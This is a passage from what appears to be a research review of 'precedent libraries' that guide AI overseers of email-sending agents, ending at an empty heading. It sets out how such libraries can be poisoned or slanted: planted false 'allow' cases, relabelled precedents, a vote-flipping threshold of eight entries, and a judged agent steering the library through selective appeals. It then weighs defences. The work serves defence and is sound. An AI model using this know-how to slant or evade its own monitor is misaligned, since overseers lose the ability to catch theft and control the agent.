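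Lee and colleagues treat overriding the reference as a failure, because the judge's task is to apply it. This is right when the reference is newer than the model's knowledge. But an overseer that overrides false references gives some protection against a corrupted library. GPT-5 would give very little, because the better a model is at following its references, the more its verdicts depend on whoever writes them.

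### A judge's own answer as the reference

A developer without a trusted reference can have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. Lin and colleagues tried this with their 11 models on 21 tasks. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging for models that could answer more than half of the questions correctly, but did worse for weaker models.

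A simple calculation shows why wrong references do harm. Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if it matches the reference. Let *g* be the share of references that are right, *a* the share of the answers under judgment that are right, and *s* the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong reference. Then, if the two models make their mistakes independently,

$$\text{accuracy}=g+(1-g)(1-a)(1-s)$$

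A judge with a right reference gets every verdict right. With a wrong reference, it rejects every right answer and is correct only about wrong answers that differ from the reference. If 60% of the answers are right and 20% of wrong answers match a wrong reference (*s* = 0.2), a judge whose references are right 90% of the time gets 93% of its verdicts right. If its references are right only 40% of the time, it gets 59% right.

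Real judges don't follow their references this strictly, but the method did tie their verdicts more closely to their own answers. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging another answer to it correctly, controlling for whether the answer being judged was right. The average correlation rose by about 0.35 with the method. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57.

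### When judges follow what they see

GPT-4o often ignored a false reference, while GPT-4.1 gave a lower score after seeing an irrelevant one. The difference may depend on how much of the answer the judge learned in training. Training can teach a model that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy, but not whether a particular summary deserves 3.9 or 4.1, or whether a marketing message breaks one company's rules.

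This explanation doesn't fit every result. In the experiment with earlier scores, judges lowered their scores for factual answers by 0.34 points on average, more than for any other kind of text, although they had presumably learned many of the facts in training. Perhaps a judge can identify an answer as correct and still be uncertain how many points it deserves. Instructions also matter. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on the general knowledge questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points.

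If the explanation is broadly right, the model is least able to recognise a false entry in a precedent library when the entry concerns local knowledge the model lacks, which is also where the library is most useful. For example, the overseer could not learn from its training data which address the company's auditor uses.

### What to expect from slanted labels

None of these experiments used a precedent library, and most of the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the results only suggest what a company should test for. If most of the precedents retrieved for an email end in "allow", the experiment with example labels suggests that the overseer will allow more emails that it should block, possibly with little change in its overall accuracy. This can happen without anyone slanting the library, because most requests are honest and so most entries will end in "allow". A library slanted toward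 "block" might have less effect on a lenient overseer but a large effect on a cautious one.

Wrong labels on nearly identical cases should make the overseer worse at catching mistakes. GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many errors when it saw the wrong label for the case it was judging. A wrongly labeled precedent would probably do less harm, because it concerns a different case. The experiment with earlier scores used only low ones, so it suggests that an old "block" would count against a corrected email but gives no direct evidence about the effect of an undeserved "allow".

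The results on references suggest that believable false precedents are more dangerous than absurd ones, at least for overseers like GPT-4o. An overseer like GPT-5 might follow both kinds if its instructions make precedents binding. If an overseer writes its own precedents, they will be least reliable on the kinds of cases it already judges badly.

As the guardrail flips show, adding any text can change some verdicts, so comparing a slanted library with no library would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the extra text. A better test keeps the same cases and changes only their labels. A company should repeat this test whenever it replaces the overseer's model, because the study of agents' opinions found that the same material can push two models in opposite directions.

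## How control of the precedent library becomes control of verdicts

An unbalanced set of examples can change an AI judge's verdicts even if nobody intended it to. Someone who wants a particular verdict could use the same effect if they can influence what the library stores, the search returns what they stored, and the returned cases change the verdict.

For one planted entry, the chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

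$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{returned}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{verdict changes}\mid\text{returned})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a thief gets a false "allow" case into the company's library one time in ten, and each of the two later steps succeeds nine times in ten. The whole attack then succeeds about 8% of the time. Most published experiments let the attacker write to the library and measure only the later steps, so they report much higher success rates than an attacker would have against a well-guarded library.

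### Who can write to the library

Almost anyone can change the contents of some stores. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of attack on question-answering systems, many of which retrieve from Wikipedia or the wider web. The paper cites a cautious estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and notes that an insider could add false texts to a company's private store.

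Attackers can add to an agent's memory, the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks, without direct access to it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who couldn't directly change the model, its instructions or the memory database. They could only send the agent ordinary messages, or get content into a tool's output or another agent's message. The agent's own software then turned this material into memories.

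A precedent library is harder to write to, because every entry needs a verdict. The sender of an email writes much of the case description, but a reviewer normally supplies the verdict. This protection disappears if the overseer automatically stores its own verdicts, because anyone whose email it allows then adds an "allow" case to the library.

Researchers have studied attacks on this step far more than defences. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 135 works published up to April 2026. Of its 64 attack papers, 42 plant content before retrieval, while only 4 of its 56 defence papers mainly protect the store being searched. These counts don't measure how often real attacks happen, and they depend on which papers the team selected from 552 eligible ones.

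### Whether the search returns a planted entry

A planted entry competes with every other entry in the store to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues tested this on three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with 100 factual questions for each collection. For each question, they chose a false answer and added five texts that supported it. In the version with the least access, the attacker couldn't see the collection, the search software or the language model answering the questions.

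The search returned five texts for each question, and on average 89% to 100% of them were planted, depending on the collection. In the smallest collection, five planted texts are about two in every million. Size gave little protection because the search ranks texts by closeness to the question, so texts about other subjects rarely outrank the planted ones. Similarly, if a company's library holds 40,000 cases but only three resemble an audit request, a planted audit case competes mainly with those three.

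An attack that relies on planted records can still fail at retrieval. Some of the attacks that Gao and colleagues studied worked only if the search returned several planted records together. When the agents checked records before storing them, 39% of these attacks got past the checks but failed because the search never returned the full set.

### Whether a returned entry changes the answer

In the PoisonedRAG experiments, language models gave the answer an attacker wanted 88% to 99% of the time when the attacker planted five texts per question. The attack worked less often when the system retrieved more than five texts, because genuine texts then appeared beside the planted ones. Getting the planted texts retrieved was not enough by itself. In one comparison, all five retrieved texts were planted, but the models gave the attacker's answer to only 2% to 6% of the questions.

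Later attacks need fewer texts. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker only one text per question, and the attacker again couldn't see the collection, the search software or the model. Their attacks succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 48% to 83% for the 2024 methods with one text. Success stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of 5, so retrieving more honest material didn't help much here.

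Both studies used models that are now old, but results on agent memory suggest that newer models aren't automatically safer. Gao and colleagues ran 1,227 cases on ten models. The agents behaved correctly 94.4% of the time without planted memories. When memories were planted and there were no defences, the agents did what the attacker wanted 62.6% of the time on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 54.7%, and the newer GPT-5 had the highest, at 66.9%.

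To check whether the planted memories had caused the change, the team also removed them and reran the same task. For the simplest attacks, which used one openly false record, 95.7% of the corrupted responses returned to normal.

The researchers then sorted the attacks by where they stopped: at storage, at retrieval, after retrieval without any effect, or not at all. With checks at storage, the agents blocked 40% of the openly false records, but 26% determined the response. The remaining third failed at one of the later steps. Records that seemed harmless until a particular situation arose were more dangerous, and 47% of them determined the response. A company that inspects entries one by one as they arrive will therefore tend to miss the most harmful ones.

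### Changing the labels on past approvals

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a task much closer to an overseer's work than answering factual questions. A model received a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, and had to approve or deny the request.

In one example, a customer asks the online game store Steam to refund a game bought nine days ago. The customer has played it for three hours, but an update has removed the online mode the store advertised. Steam's policy guarantees refunds only below two hours of play and leaves other requests to a reviewer's discretion. Without precedents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six attempts. When given three near-copies of the request as precedents, all marked "deny", it approved the request in none of six attempts. When the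 researchers changed those three labels to "approve", it approved the request in all six.

They repeated this with 65 requests under nine paraphrased real policies. All 65 were close calls, meaning DeepSeek had approved each one in some early attempts and denied it in others. The researchers varied the labels on the three past cases separately from the facts.

| Label on the three past cases | Approval rate when their facts supported approval | Approval rate when their facts supported denial |
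|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| No label | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by an average of 41.7 points (38.5 in the first column and 44.9 in the second). On the same requests, the effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

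The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved a request less often when the cases shown with it clearly deserved approval, because the request looked weaker by comparison. The effect was about as large on requests that human judges would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it wasn't simply correcting mistakes.

The label effect depended heavily on similarity. When the three cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their labels moved approval by 9 points, compared with 43 when they were near-copies of the request itself. A library that holds only loosely related cases therefore gives its editor much less power over any one verdict. But the search retrieves cases by similarity, and surface twins are by definition near-copies.

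Yao and colleagues also tested a small store with a quarter of its labels reversed, from which a keyword search chose three cases for each request. Reversing labels at random moved decisions 18 points toward the false labels, while reversing the same share among the cases the search ranked highest moved them 40 points. Both stores were 75% accurate, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a library resists someone who knows which labels to reverse.

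### The margin of a vote

Some overseers count the verdicts of precedents instead of reading the cases, so one can calculate exactly how many false entries would change a verdict. The system built by Lu and colleagues takes the majority verdict of 16 cases from a library of 40,000 and breaks ties in favor of the more similar cases.

Suppose all 16 retrieved cases have the right label and are similar enough to the new case to vote. An attacker adds *m* false entries that are closer to the new case than any honest one. They take the top *m* places and push out the *m* lowest-ranked honest cases:

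| False entries ranked on top | Honest cases left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | Right verdict |
| 7 | 9 | Right verdict, nine votes to seven |
| 8 | 8 | A tie, which the false entries win because they are closer |
| 9 | 7 | Wrong verdict, nine votes to seven |

With *k* retrieved cases, the attacker wins when

$$m \ge k-m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m \ge \frac{k}{2}$$

Eight false entries, or 0.02% of the library, are the fewest that can change the verdict. The formula doesn't include the library's size, so eight would also be enough among four million cases. But false entries affect only new cases that lie close to them, so an attacker who wants to change verdicts on several unrelated kinds of email needs a separate group of entries for each kind.

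The margin is often smaller than this. If 5 of the 16 cases are already wrong, as few as three more false entries could be enough to change the verdict, provided they replace correct cases. The similarity requirement can also shrink the margin. If only six correct cases are similar enough to vote, six false entries are enough to decide the verdict.

Eight wrong entries can also arise without an attacker, if a reviewer misjudges one kind of email and repeats the mistake across a batch of eight. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can multiply an error and overwhelm a vote, and they recommend keeping the cases in a library distinct.

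Counting precedents as votes is in one respect safer than having an overseer read them. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one planted text often changed a language model's answer, whereas in a vote a planted entry counts only once. But a vote can't reject an absurd precedent, so if eight false entries allow a stolen customer file to leave the company, the vote allows it too.

### What carries over from question answering

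The first premise is the most likely to fail for a company's overseer, because outsiders normally can't add reviewed cases to a private library the way they can edit Wikipedia. The success rates of about 90% therefore apply mainly to insiders, to outsiders who have broken in, and to libraries where cases are added automatically.

The second premise probably also holds for a precedent library, since it uses the same kind of search. It may be easier to satisfy there, because a company's audit requests follow a standard form and anyone who has seen a few can roughly predict the next one.

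The third premise is harder to transfer, partly because an overseer has so few possible verdicts. A question-answering system almost never gives one particular false answer by accident, so if it gives that answer 90% of the time under attack, the attack caused nearly all of those errors. An overseer that chooses between "allow" and "block" will sometimes allow a theft even without an attack, so the useful measure is how much the attack raises its error rate. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the model approved 55.1% of the close calls when it saw no precedents, and 73.6% when it saw cases that deserved denial but were labelled "approve". The false labels raised the approval rate by 18.5 points compared with no precedents, and by 44.9 points compared with the same cases correctly labelled.

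An overseer that reads its precedents may also disagree with them. On requests that DeepSeek always denied when it had no precedents, changing the precedents' labels made no measurable difference, although those precedents came from other requests and would have had a weak effect anyway. Meta's filter for image prompts also resisted false "safe" labels. So planted cases probably won't persuade an overseer to allow an obvious theft. They are more likely to work on a request like the false auditor's, where the overseer doesn't know the right address and has good reason to rely on the company's past decisions.

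All of this evidence comes from experiments, and none of the studies documents a real attack on a working overseer's precedent library. The lack of known incidents is only weak reassurance, because such libraries are still fairly new and a company might not notice that eight of its 40,000 cases were false.

### Outsiders and the operator

Four parties can influence a precedent library: outsiders, the company that operates it, the system being judged and the overseer. They differ in how they get access and in whether they need to falsify anything.

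An outsider usually has to insert false entries into the library, and may want to influence only one verdict, such as whether a single email is allowed. Other attackers try to influence many cases that they can't identify in advance. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers cover attacks of this kind, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address them. In the company's case, such an attack would be a group of entries that made the overseer more lenient toward every request that mentions an audit.

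The operator controls the library by design. In the system that Lu and colleagues built, the reasons stored with each case don't count toward the vote, so whoever sets the labels controls the verdicts. Chen and colleagues, who built Meta's filter, point out that keeping several libraries is cheaper than building several models. A company could therefore run one model under one published rule and still treat two groups of customers differently by giving each group its own library.

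An operator's control of the library is usually legitimate, as when the company relabelled old cases after moving audits to a secure portal. But the software can't distinguish such an edit from poisoning unless the company records who may change what. Even an authorised edit is less visible than a change to the rule, because customers can read a new sentence in a published policy but can't see that several hundred old verdicts have been reversed.

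### The judged system as a repeat litigant

An AI system can influence the precedents used to judge it, because its own records often become the cases. The office agent writes a summary of each email it proposes to send. If the library stores those summaries, the judge will assess the agent's later emails using the agent's own account of its earlier ones. In memory experiments by Gao and colleagues, content from tools and other agents corrupted behaviour more often than content typed by users, so machine-produced records deserve at least as much suspicion as messages from strangers.

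The agent, or the firm that sells it, could also influence the library without making any false statements. The legal scholar Marc Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* describes how this happens in courts. It contrasts "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car accident, with "repeat players", such as the insurance company on the other side. The injured person has one case and wants the most money from it. The insurer expects thousands of similar cases, so it also cares about the rule each decision sets. It can settle cases likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fight those likely to set a favorable one.

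Every judgment in the resulting body of precedent may be correct, but the collection still favours the insurer because the cases it would have lost never reached judgment. Galanter called the essay speculative, didn't measure the effect, and didn't claim that such tactics were the main force behind legal rules.

An AI overseer is in a similar situation. Suppose the company lets people appeal when the overseer blocks something, and stores each appeal decision as a precedent. The firm that sells the office agent sees thousands of blocked emails. It can appeal the ones it expects to win and accept the rest. A customer whose data the agent mishandled may appear once and never appeal. After a year, the library holds mostly appeals that ended in "allow", all correctly decided.

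*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly such a selection can affect a model. Six models formed lasting memories from past experiences and then chose how to act in a new situation. The experiment varied only which genuine experiences the memory kept, not the original pool or the number kept. In multiple-choice tests, the slanted selection changed between 52% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 84% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) of the decisions that each model got right both without any memory and with a fair selection.

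For four of the six models, a slanted selection of true records changed decisions more often than writing the misleading content directly into memory. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 52% of its decisions with the true records and 20% with the direct entry. Perhaps models give more weight to a pattern in their own experience than to an unsupported statement. The two tests used different questions, though, so the comparison is rough.

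DeepSeek V4 Flash made the right decision on 96.2% of the same questions when it could learn from the whole pool, but on only 28.8% after the slanted selection. The full pool also gave it more evidence, so balance may not explain the whole difference. Pan and colleagues designed their scenarios to test whether models are susceptible, and they don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

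The models in that study condensed their experiences into general guidance, while most overseers read separate cases. The approval experiment by Yao and colleagues is closer to how most overseers work, and it suggests a smaller effect. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests when it saw three correctly labelled approvals, and 28.7% when it saw three correctly labelled denials. Someone who chose only between true cases could therefore move its approval rate by about 15 points, roughly a third of the change produced with false labels. Both rates are below the 55.1% that DeepSeek approved with no precedents, so in this experiment selected true cases could make the model stricter but not more lenient. Even approvals lowered the rate, because strong ones made a borderline request look weak by comparison.

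An overseer that decides by counting the votes of precedents has no such counterweight. If most appeals in its library ended in "allow", most of the votes will be for "allow". Lu and colleagues caution that a label can dominate simply because the library stores more cases with it.

### The overseer's own mistakes

An overseer that stores its own verdicts can corrupt its library without anyone trying to. Yang found that storing verdicts without checking them improved accuracy by only about two points and could spoil the verdicts for a whole category of actions. A mistake is most likely to spread where the library has few cases, because there are few others to offset it.

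Correct and harmless records can also cause problems as they accumulate. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied office assistants that remember earlier emails, memos and appointments. In one illustration, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient's treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The storage and search work as intended, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and includes them in its reply.

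To see whether such failures grow with memory, the researchers froze each assistant's memory at several points and gave it the same set of requests at each one. They attributed a failure to memory only if the same model answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved. The failure rate rose as memory grew, in assistants with several kinds of memory. Shuffling the order of the earlier tasks made little difference, so the cause was mainly the memory's contents. Many of the test requests came from a set that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates are higher than in everyday office use.

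The team needed the frozen snapshots because a simple count of failures over time is misleading. When they ran an assistant through an Enron employee's emails from the months before the energy company collapsed, failures increased over time. But they also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the emails had become more sensitive. Similarly, if a company's overseer makes more mistakes each month, the library may be getting worse or the requests may be getting harder.

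## Safeguards that keep the benefit and limit the control

A company can check a precedent before it enters the library, while it is stored there, when the search returns it, and when the overseer uses it. Researchers have mostly tested these safeguards one at a time, and often on systems that answer questions or screen chatbot requests rather than on overseers with precedent libraries.

### Storing a case only when two judges agree

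An overseer that writes its own precedents can have a second judge confirm each one. Yang tested this on 98 agent actions, mostly ones whose danger lies in their purpose. Two Claude models judged each candidate case separately, and the system stored the case only if their verdicts matched. The table shows how often the system judged actions correctly with different kinds of memory.

| How the system used past cases | Correct verdicts |
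|---|---|
| Copied the verdict of a similar case, with no judge | About 58% |
| Judge with no past cases | 70% |
| Judge with past cases and unchecked AI verdicts | 72% |
| Judge with past cases and true verdicts | 79% |
| Judge with past cases on which two AI judges agreed | 84% |

Copying did little better than always guessing the most common verdict, and Yang found no similarity level at which copied verdicts were right 95% of the time.

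Adding a second judge removed most of the bad precedents and raised the share of stored verdicts that were correct from 70% to 97%. The system kept only the 62% of candidates on which the two judges agreed. Out of every 100 candidates, it stored about 60 correct verdicts and 2 wrong ones, and discarded about 10 correct verdicts and 28 wrong ones. This required a second model call for each candidate. The discarded cases probably included many of the hardest ones, where a good precedent would have been most useful.

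Oddly, this memory beat one with true verdicts, which Yang describes as the ceiling, and the paper does not explain why. The gap is only about five of the 98 test actions, so it may be chance. The judges may also have agreed mostly on clearer cases, which are easier to learn from. The gap with unchecked verdicts is more convincing, at about 11 actions, but it also comes from one small test.

Yang also simulated 30 streams of 1,500 actions each. Accuracy on the harder actions rose from 71% to 80% as the memory filled. The simulation reused verdicts that Yang had already measured, so it could not show whether mistakes in the memory would cause further mistakes.

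No one attacked the system in these tests, so the only false precedents came from the judges' own errors. An attacker would look for errors that both judges make. Suppose a thief's email convinces one judge that an audit is genuine. The second judge can't see the register of contractors either, so it will probably agree, and a false "allow" case will be added to the library. Telephoning the audit firm would be a much better check, because it adds a fact that neither judge had.

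### Checking a sample of each batch

Human reviewers can't inspect every case on a busy platform. Lu and colleagues describe a rule for their moderation library that requires checking only a sample. New cases first go into a separate store that the search can't reach. Moderators then re-judge some of them, and the batch may enter the library if they agree with at least 95% of the recorded verdicts. Otherwise the batch stays in the separate store for correction.

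This rule limits the average error in a batch, but it doesn't limit how the errors cluster. Suppose a batch of 1,000 cases contains eight false "allow" verdicts on audit emails, enough to decide a vote of 16 precedents, and no other mistakes. The batch is 99.2% correct. If moderators check 100 cases chosen at random, there is about a 43% chance that they see none of the eight:

$$0.9^{8}\approx 0.43$$

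Even if they find one or two, the sample is still at least 98% correct and the batch passes. They would presumably correct those, but the rest would enter the library. A company could reduce this risk by grouping similar cases, checking some from every group, and inspecting the whole group if two similar errors turn up.

Lu and colleagues also tested how each case would affect posts with known verdicts, and used the results to set how similar a post must be for the case to vote on it. This could weaken some false entries, because a harmful post marked "safe" would cause mistakes on similar harmful posts in the test set. It can't help if the test set has no similar posts, as is likely for a new kind of fraud.

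Neither admission rule stops a party from choosing which true cases to submit. If the firm that sells the office agent appeals only the blocks it expects to have overturned, every resulting precedent may be correct and pass both checks.

### Recording where each precedent came from

A provenance record states where an entry came from. For a precedent, it should include who submitted the case, who decided it, whether and how anyone checked the verdict, and which version of the rule applied. The search can then give less weight to entries that no one has checked.

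*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a monitor that screens requests to a language model. The monitor's memory holds short descriptions of harmful tactics, each paired with the conditions under which a similar request is harmless. The researchers planted entries designed to make the monitor refuse harmless requests.

| Planted entries | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
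| None | 10.8% |
| Planted through false feedback, at a rate of 20% | 15.4% |
| Written straight into the store, at a rate of 20% | 32.1% |
| The same, with unchecked entries given a tenth of the normal weight | 10.8% |

The weight works by multiplying each entry's similarity score. If *w* is the weight and *a* and *b* are the embeddings of the request and the entry, the score is

$$w\times\frac{1+\cos(a,b)}{2}$$

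An unchecked entry that matches the request perfectly scores 0.1, while a checked entry whose embedding has no similarity to the request's (a cosine of 0) scores 0.5. Almost any checked entry therefore outranks every unchecked one, and all the planted entries disappeared from the search results. In effect, the company doesn't use new entries until someone has checked them, so it loses some of the speed that made an editable library attractive.

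The method also depends on accurate records. Entries from the monitor's normal learning process received full weight, so the lower weight would not have stopped the entries planted through false feedback. It also would not stop an insider with permission to approve cases, or someone who has stolen a reviewer's password. The database should at least take the author's identity from the login and not from the entry, where anyone could write "checked by the legal department".

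Choi and colleagues also planted entries meant to get harmful requests accepted. The monitor accepted at most 2.5% of harmful requests with these entries, compared with 2.1% without them. This is encouraging, but the attackers did not know the monitor's instructions, and the requests came from a benchmark of clearly harmful behaviour. False precedents have more influence on close calls, such as the refund requests studied by Yao and colleagues.

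### Removing near-duplicates without losing surface twins

Several copies of one bad precedent can outvote better cases. Choi and colleagues reject a new entry if its cosine similarity to an existing one is above 0.85. In a library where cases are counted as votes, a filter like this could reduce eight nearly identical false cases to one.

Removing duplicates may also improve ordinary accuracy. Lu and colleagues kept their library at 40,000 cases and raised the share with near-duplicates from zero to 75%, and the average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. They planted no false cases, so the loss presumably came from the reduced variety of cases, which formed only 17,240 distinct groups at 75%.

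A simple filter for near-duplicates would also reject surface twins, which look alike but need different verdicts. If the library already holds a real auditor's email marked "allow", the filter would reject a thief's copy marked "block", although that may be the most useful case the company could add. If a false entry arrived first, the filter could also reject later, correct versions of the same case. A better filter would remove a near-duplicate only when its verdict and reasons match the existing entry's, and would send conflicting pairs to a reviewer.

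Some experimental evidence supports storing similar harmful and harmless cases together. When Choi and colleagues stopped their system from learning from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, it refused 26.2% of harmless agent tasks instead of 6.3%, and accepted 28.3% of harmful ones instead of 25.9%.

### Balancing the verdicts

Unequal numbers of "allow" and "block" examples can bias an overseer, as the experiment with the video judge showed. Lu and colleagues found a similar problem in their voting system. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, and recall for the worst-recognised label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

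A library with 20,000 cases of each kind could still supply unbalanced precedents for a particular email, for example if almost all the audit cases end in "allow". A company could avoid this by retrieving equal numbers of each kind for every email, as Meta's filter does for image prompts. An overseer that reads precedents would then always see some on both sides.

Retrieving equal numbers of "allow" and "block" cases makes it harder for many false "allow" cases to crowd out every "block" case. False cases can still fill all the "allow" places, and the nearest "block" case may have little to do with the new email. The overseer also can't tell from equal numbers how common each verdict is, which might make it too suspicious of ordinary requests. The method can't work with a simple vote, because every vote would end in a tie.

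### Filtering out texts that disagree with the rest

Some filters look for planted texts after the search has returned them. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model and measures how each retrieved text changes that model's internal state just before it answers. It represents each change as a list of numbers, subtracts what the texts have in common, and looks for texts that differ from the majority.

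To find the centre of the majority, they use the geometric median, the point *x* with the smallest total distance to all the lists $z_i$:

$$c=\arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-z_i\rVert$$

A few extreme points can shift an ordinary average a long way but have much less effect on this median. The filter scores each text by its distance from the centre and from its nearest neighbours, then keeps at most half of the texts, rounded up. For ten retrieved texts, it needs 11 passes through the separate model.

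Quan and colleagues report that attacks rarely succeeded on three question-answering datasets, and that accuracy was close to that of an unprotected system. They also prove that the filter removes every planted text if planted texts make up less than half of the results, honest texts resemble one another in their effect on the model, and planted texts differ clearly enough from honest ones.

The first condition can fail badly. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, planted texts made up nearly all of the search results, so the genuine texts would have been the outliers.

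The second condition suits questions with one true answer better than it suits precedents, because honest past cases often disagree when their facts differ. In the customer-file example, only the case of the blocked impostor shows what a fraud looks like, and a filter that favours the majority might well remove it. A company that uses such a filter on precedents should first test it on surface twins, and should probably send an unusual case to a reviewer instead of hiding it from the overseer.

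### Judging with each precedent separately

A planted text can do more damage when a model reads it together with all the other retrieved texts. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) limits this damage by splitting the retrieved texts into small groups. The model answers the question from each group separately, and software combines the answers, so a planted text can spoil only the answer from its own group.

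Free-text answers are hard to combine because different wordings, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest", can mean the same thing. Xiang and colleagues count shared keywords or combine the model's probabilities for each next word. An overseer's verdicts are easier to combine because they come from a short list, so software can count them.

Suppose the overseer judges an email ten times, each time with a different precedent. Let *r* be the number of right verdicts without an attack and *w* the number of wrong ones. At worst, each planted precedent replaces one that led to a right verdict and produces a wrong verdict instead, which reduces the lead by two. The majority therefore stays right with *m* planted precedents as long as

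$$r-w>2m$$

If eight verdicts are right and two are wrong, the lead is six, so the result survives any two planted precedents. Three could produce a tie. This is a guarantee in Xiang and colleagues' sense, because it holds whatever the planted texts contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Testing against known attacks can't establish that, since someone may later find a better attack.

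The company can apply the same reasoning to a live email without knowing the right verdict. If the ten verdicts split nine to one, the lead is eight, so three planted precedents can't have decided the result. If they split six to four, one planted precedent could have turned a tie into a majority, and the email should go to a person.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. An attack might fail on the others too, but the method can't guarantee it. The researchers mostly allowed one malicious text among ten. In tests with real attacks, the success rate of the attacks fell from more than 90% to about 10%.

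The main drawbacks of reading each case separately are extra model calls and the loss of comparison between cases. An overseer that sees a real audit next to a fraud may notice that the register distinguishes them, but may miss this if it sees each case alone. In the *AgentAuditor* experiments by Luo and colleagues, the large improvement came from showing the judge three similar cases together, and it is unclear how much would remain if the judge read them separately. Larger groups preserve some comparison and need fewer calls, but one planted precedent can then spoil the whole group's verdict.

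The guarantee also requires useful texts to outnumber malicious ones, and no way of combining answers can remove this limit. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the texts alone.

Later researchers have extended this approach. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines retrieved passages in a way that provably limits how far planted passages can shift their overall meaning. It also requires a minimum level of accuracy, so that a system can't appear secure just by refusing to answer. Overseers need the same requirement, since a monitor could prevent theft by email simply by blocking every email. Three of the researchers behind the 2024 system also worked on ReliabilityRAG, a provably robust defence for web search cited in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026).

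### Waiting for more evidence

A library can also hold back a lesson until several cases support it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studied a monitor that learns from users' reports of its mistakes. A language model turns the reports into general rules, and the system counts how many reports support or contradict each rule. A rule with one supporting report and no contradictions has a perfect record but very little evidence.

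The system therefore uses a cautious estimate of each rule's accuracy, a value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. If the system starts with no view about the accuracy and sees *s* supporting reports and no contradictions, the estimate is

$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}$$

The monitor uses a rule only when the rule's estimate reaches 0.55. One supporting report gives an estimate of 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule with no contradictions needs five supporting reports. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven.

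Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three sets of privacy and safety decisions. In some runs, they randomly reversed 20% of the verdicts in users' reports. The table gives the average F1 scores at the end.

| What the monitor could use | Correct reports | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General rules, used immediately | 0.936 | 0.857 |
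| Full system without the waiting rule | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| Full system | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Waiting made almost no difference when the reports were correct, but it preserved much of the benefit when many were wrong. Individual past cases, the closest match to a precedent library, helped less than general rules but also lost less when the reports were wrong. A mistaken case affects only similar cases, while a mistaken rule can affect many different ones.

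A deliberate campaign is harder to resist than random mistakes, which partly cancel out. Five coordinated false reports could satisfy the waiting rule. Fewer may be enough, because a new rule starts with credit for every report in that day's batch that has the same recommended verdict, whatever its subject. The full system also creates narrow local rules for surface twins, which are similar cases with opposite verdicts, and these rules don't have to wait. Kim and colleagues exempted them because waiting would hide the distinctions they describe. The exemption leaves less protection around surface twins, where an attacker is most likely to try.

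A company that adopts a waiting rule should count independent sources instead of reports. It also needs a faster route for authorised changes. If auditors must use a secure portal from Monday, the overseer shouldn't need five mistakes before it learns the new policy.

### Deleting precedents that mislead

Other bad precedents can be spotted only after they cause a mistake. In the system built by Choi and colleagues, a language model reviews each outcome, then creates, revises or deletes an entry, or leaves the memory unchanged. It deletes entries that misled the monitor.

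In one test, the monitor faced kinds of attack that were missing from its initial memory, and the memory changed as it worked. The F1 score improved clearly in 11 of 12 streams of requests, but the monitor also refused more harmless requests in 11 of the 12 streams. In the stream with the largest improvement, it accepted 34.5% of harmful agent tasks instead of 73.9%, but refused 17.0% of harmless ones instead of 5.1%. These results reflect all four kinds of change, so they don't show how much deletion contributed.

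Deletion also comes too late for the first victim, because the company must discover that an email went to a thief before it can delete the precedent that misled the overseer. An attacker who controls the feedback might use the same process to delete good precedents. The system removes deleted entries from the store, but a company would do better to mark them as overruled and exclude them from the search. Reviewers could then see what the overseer had relied on and restore any case removed by mistake.

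### Recording a verdict before seeing the precedents

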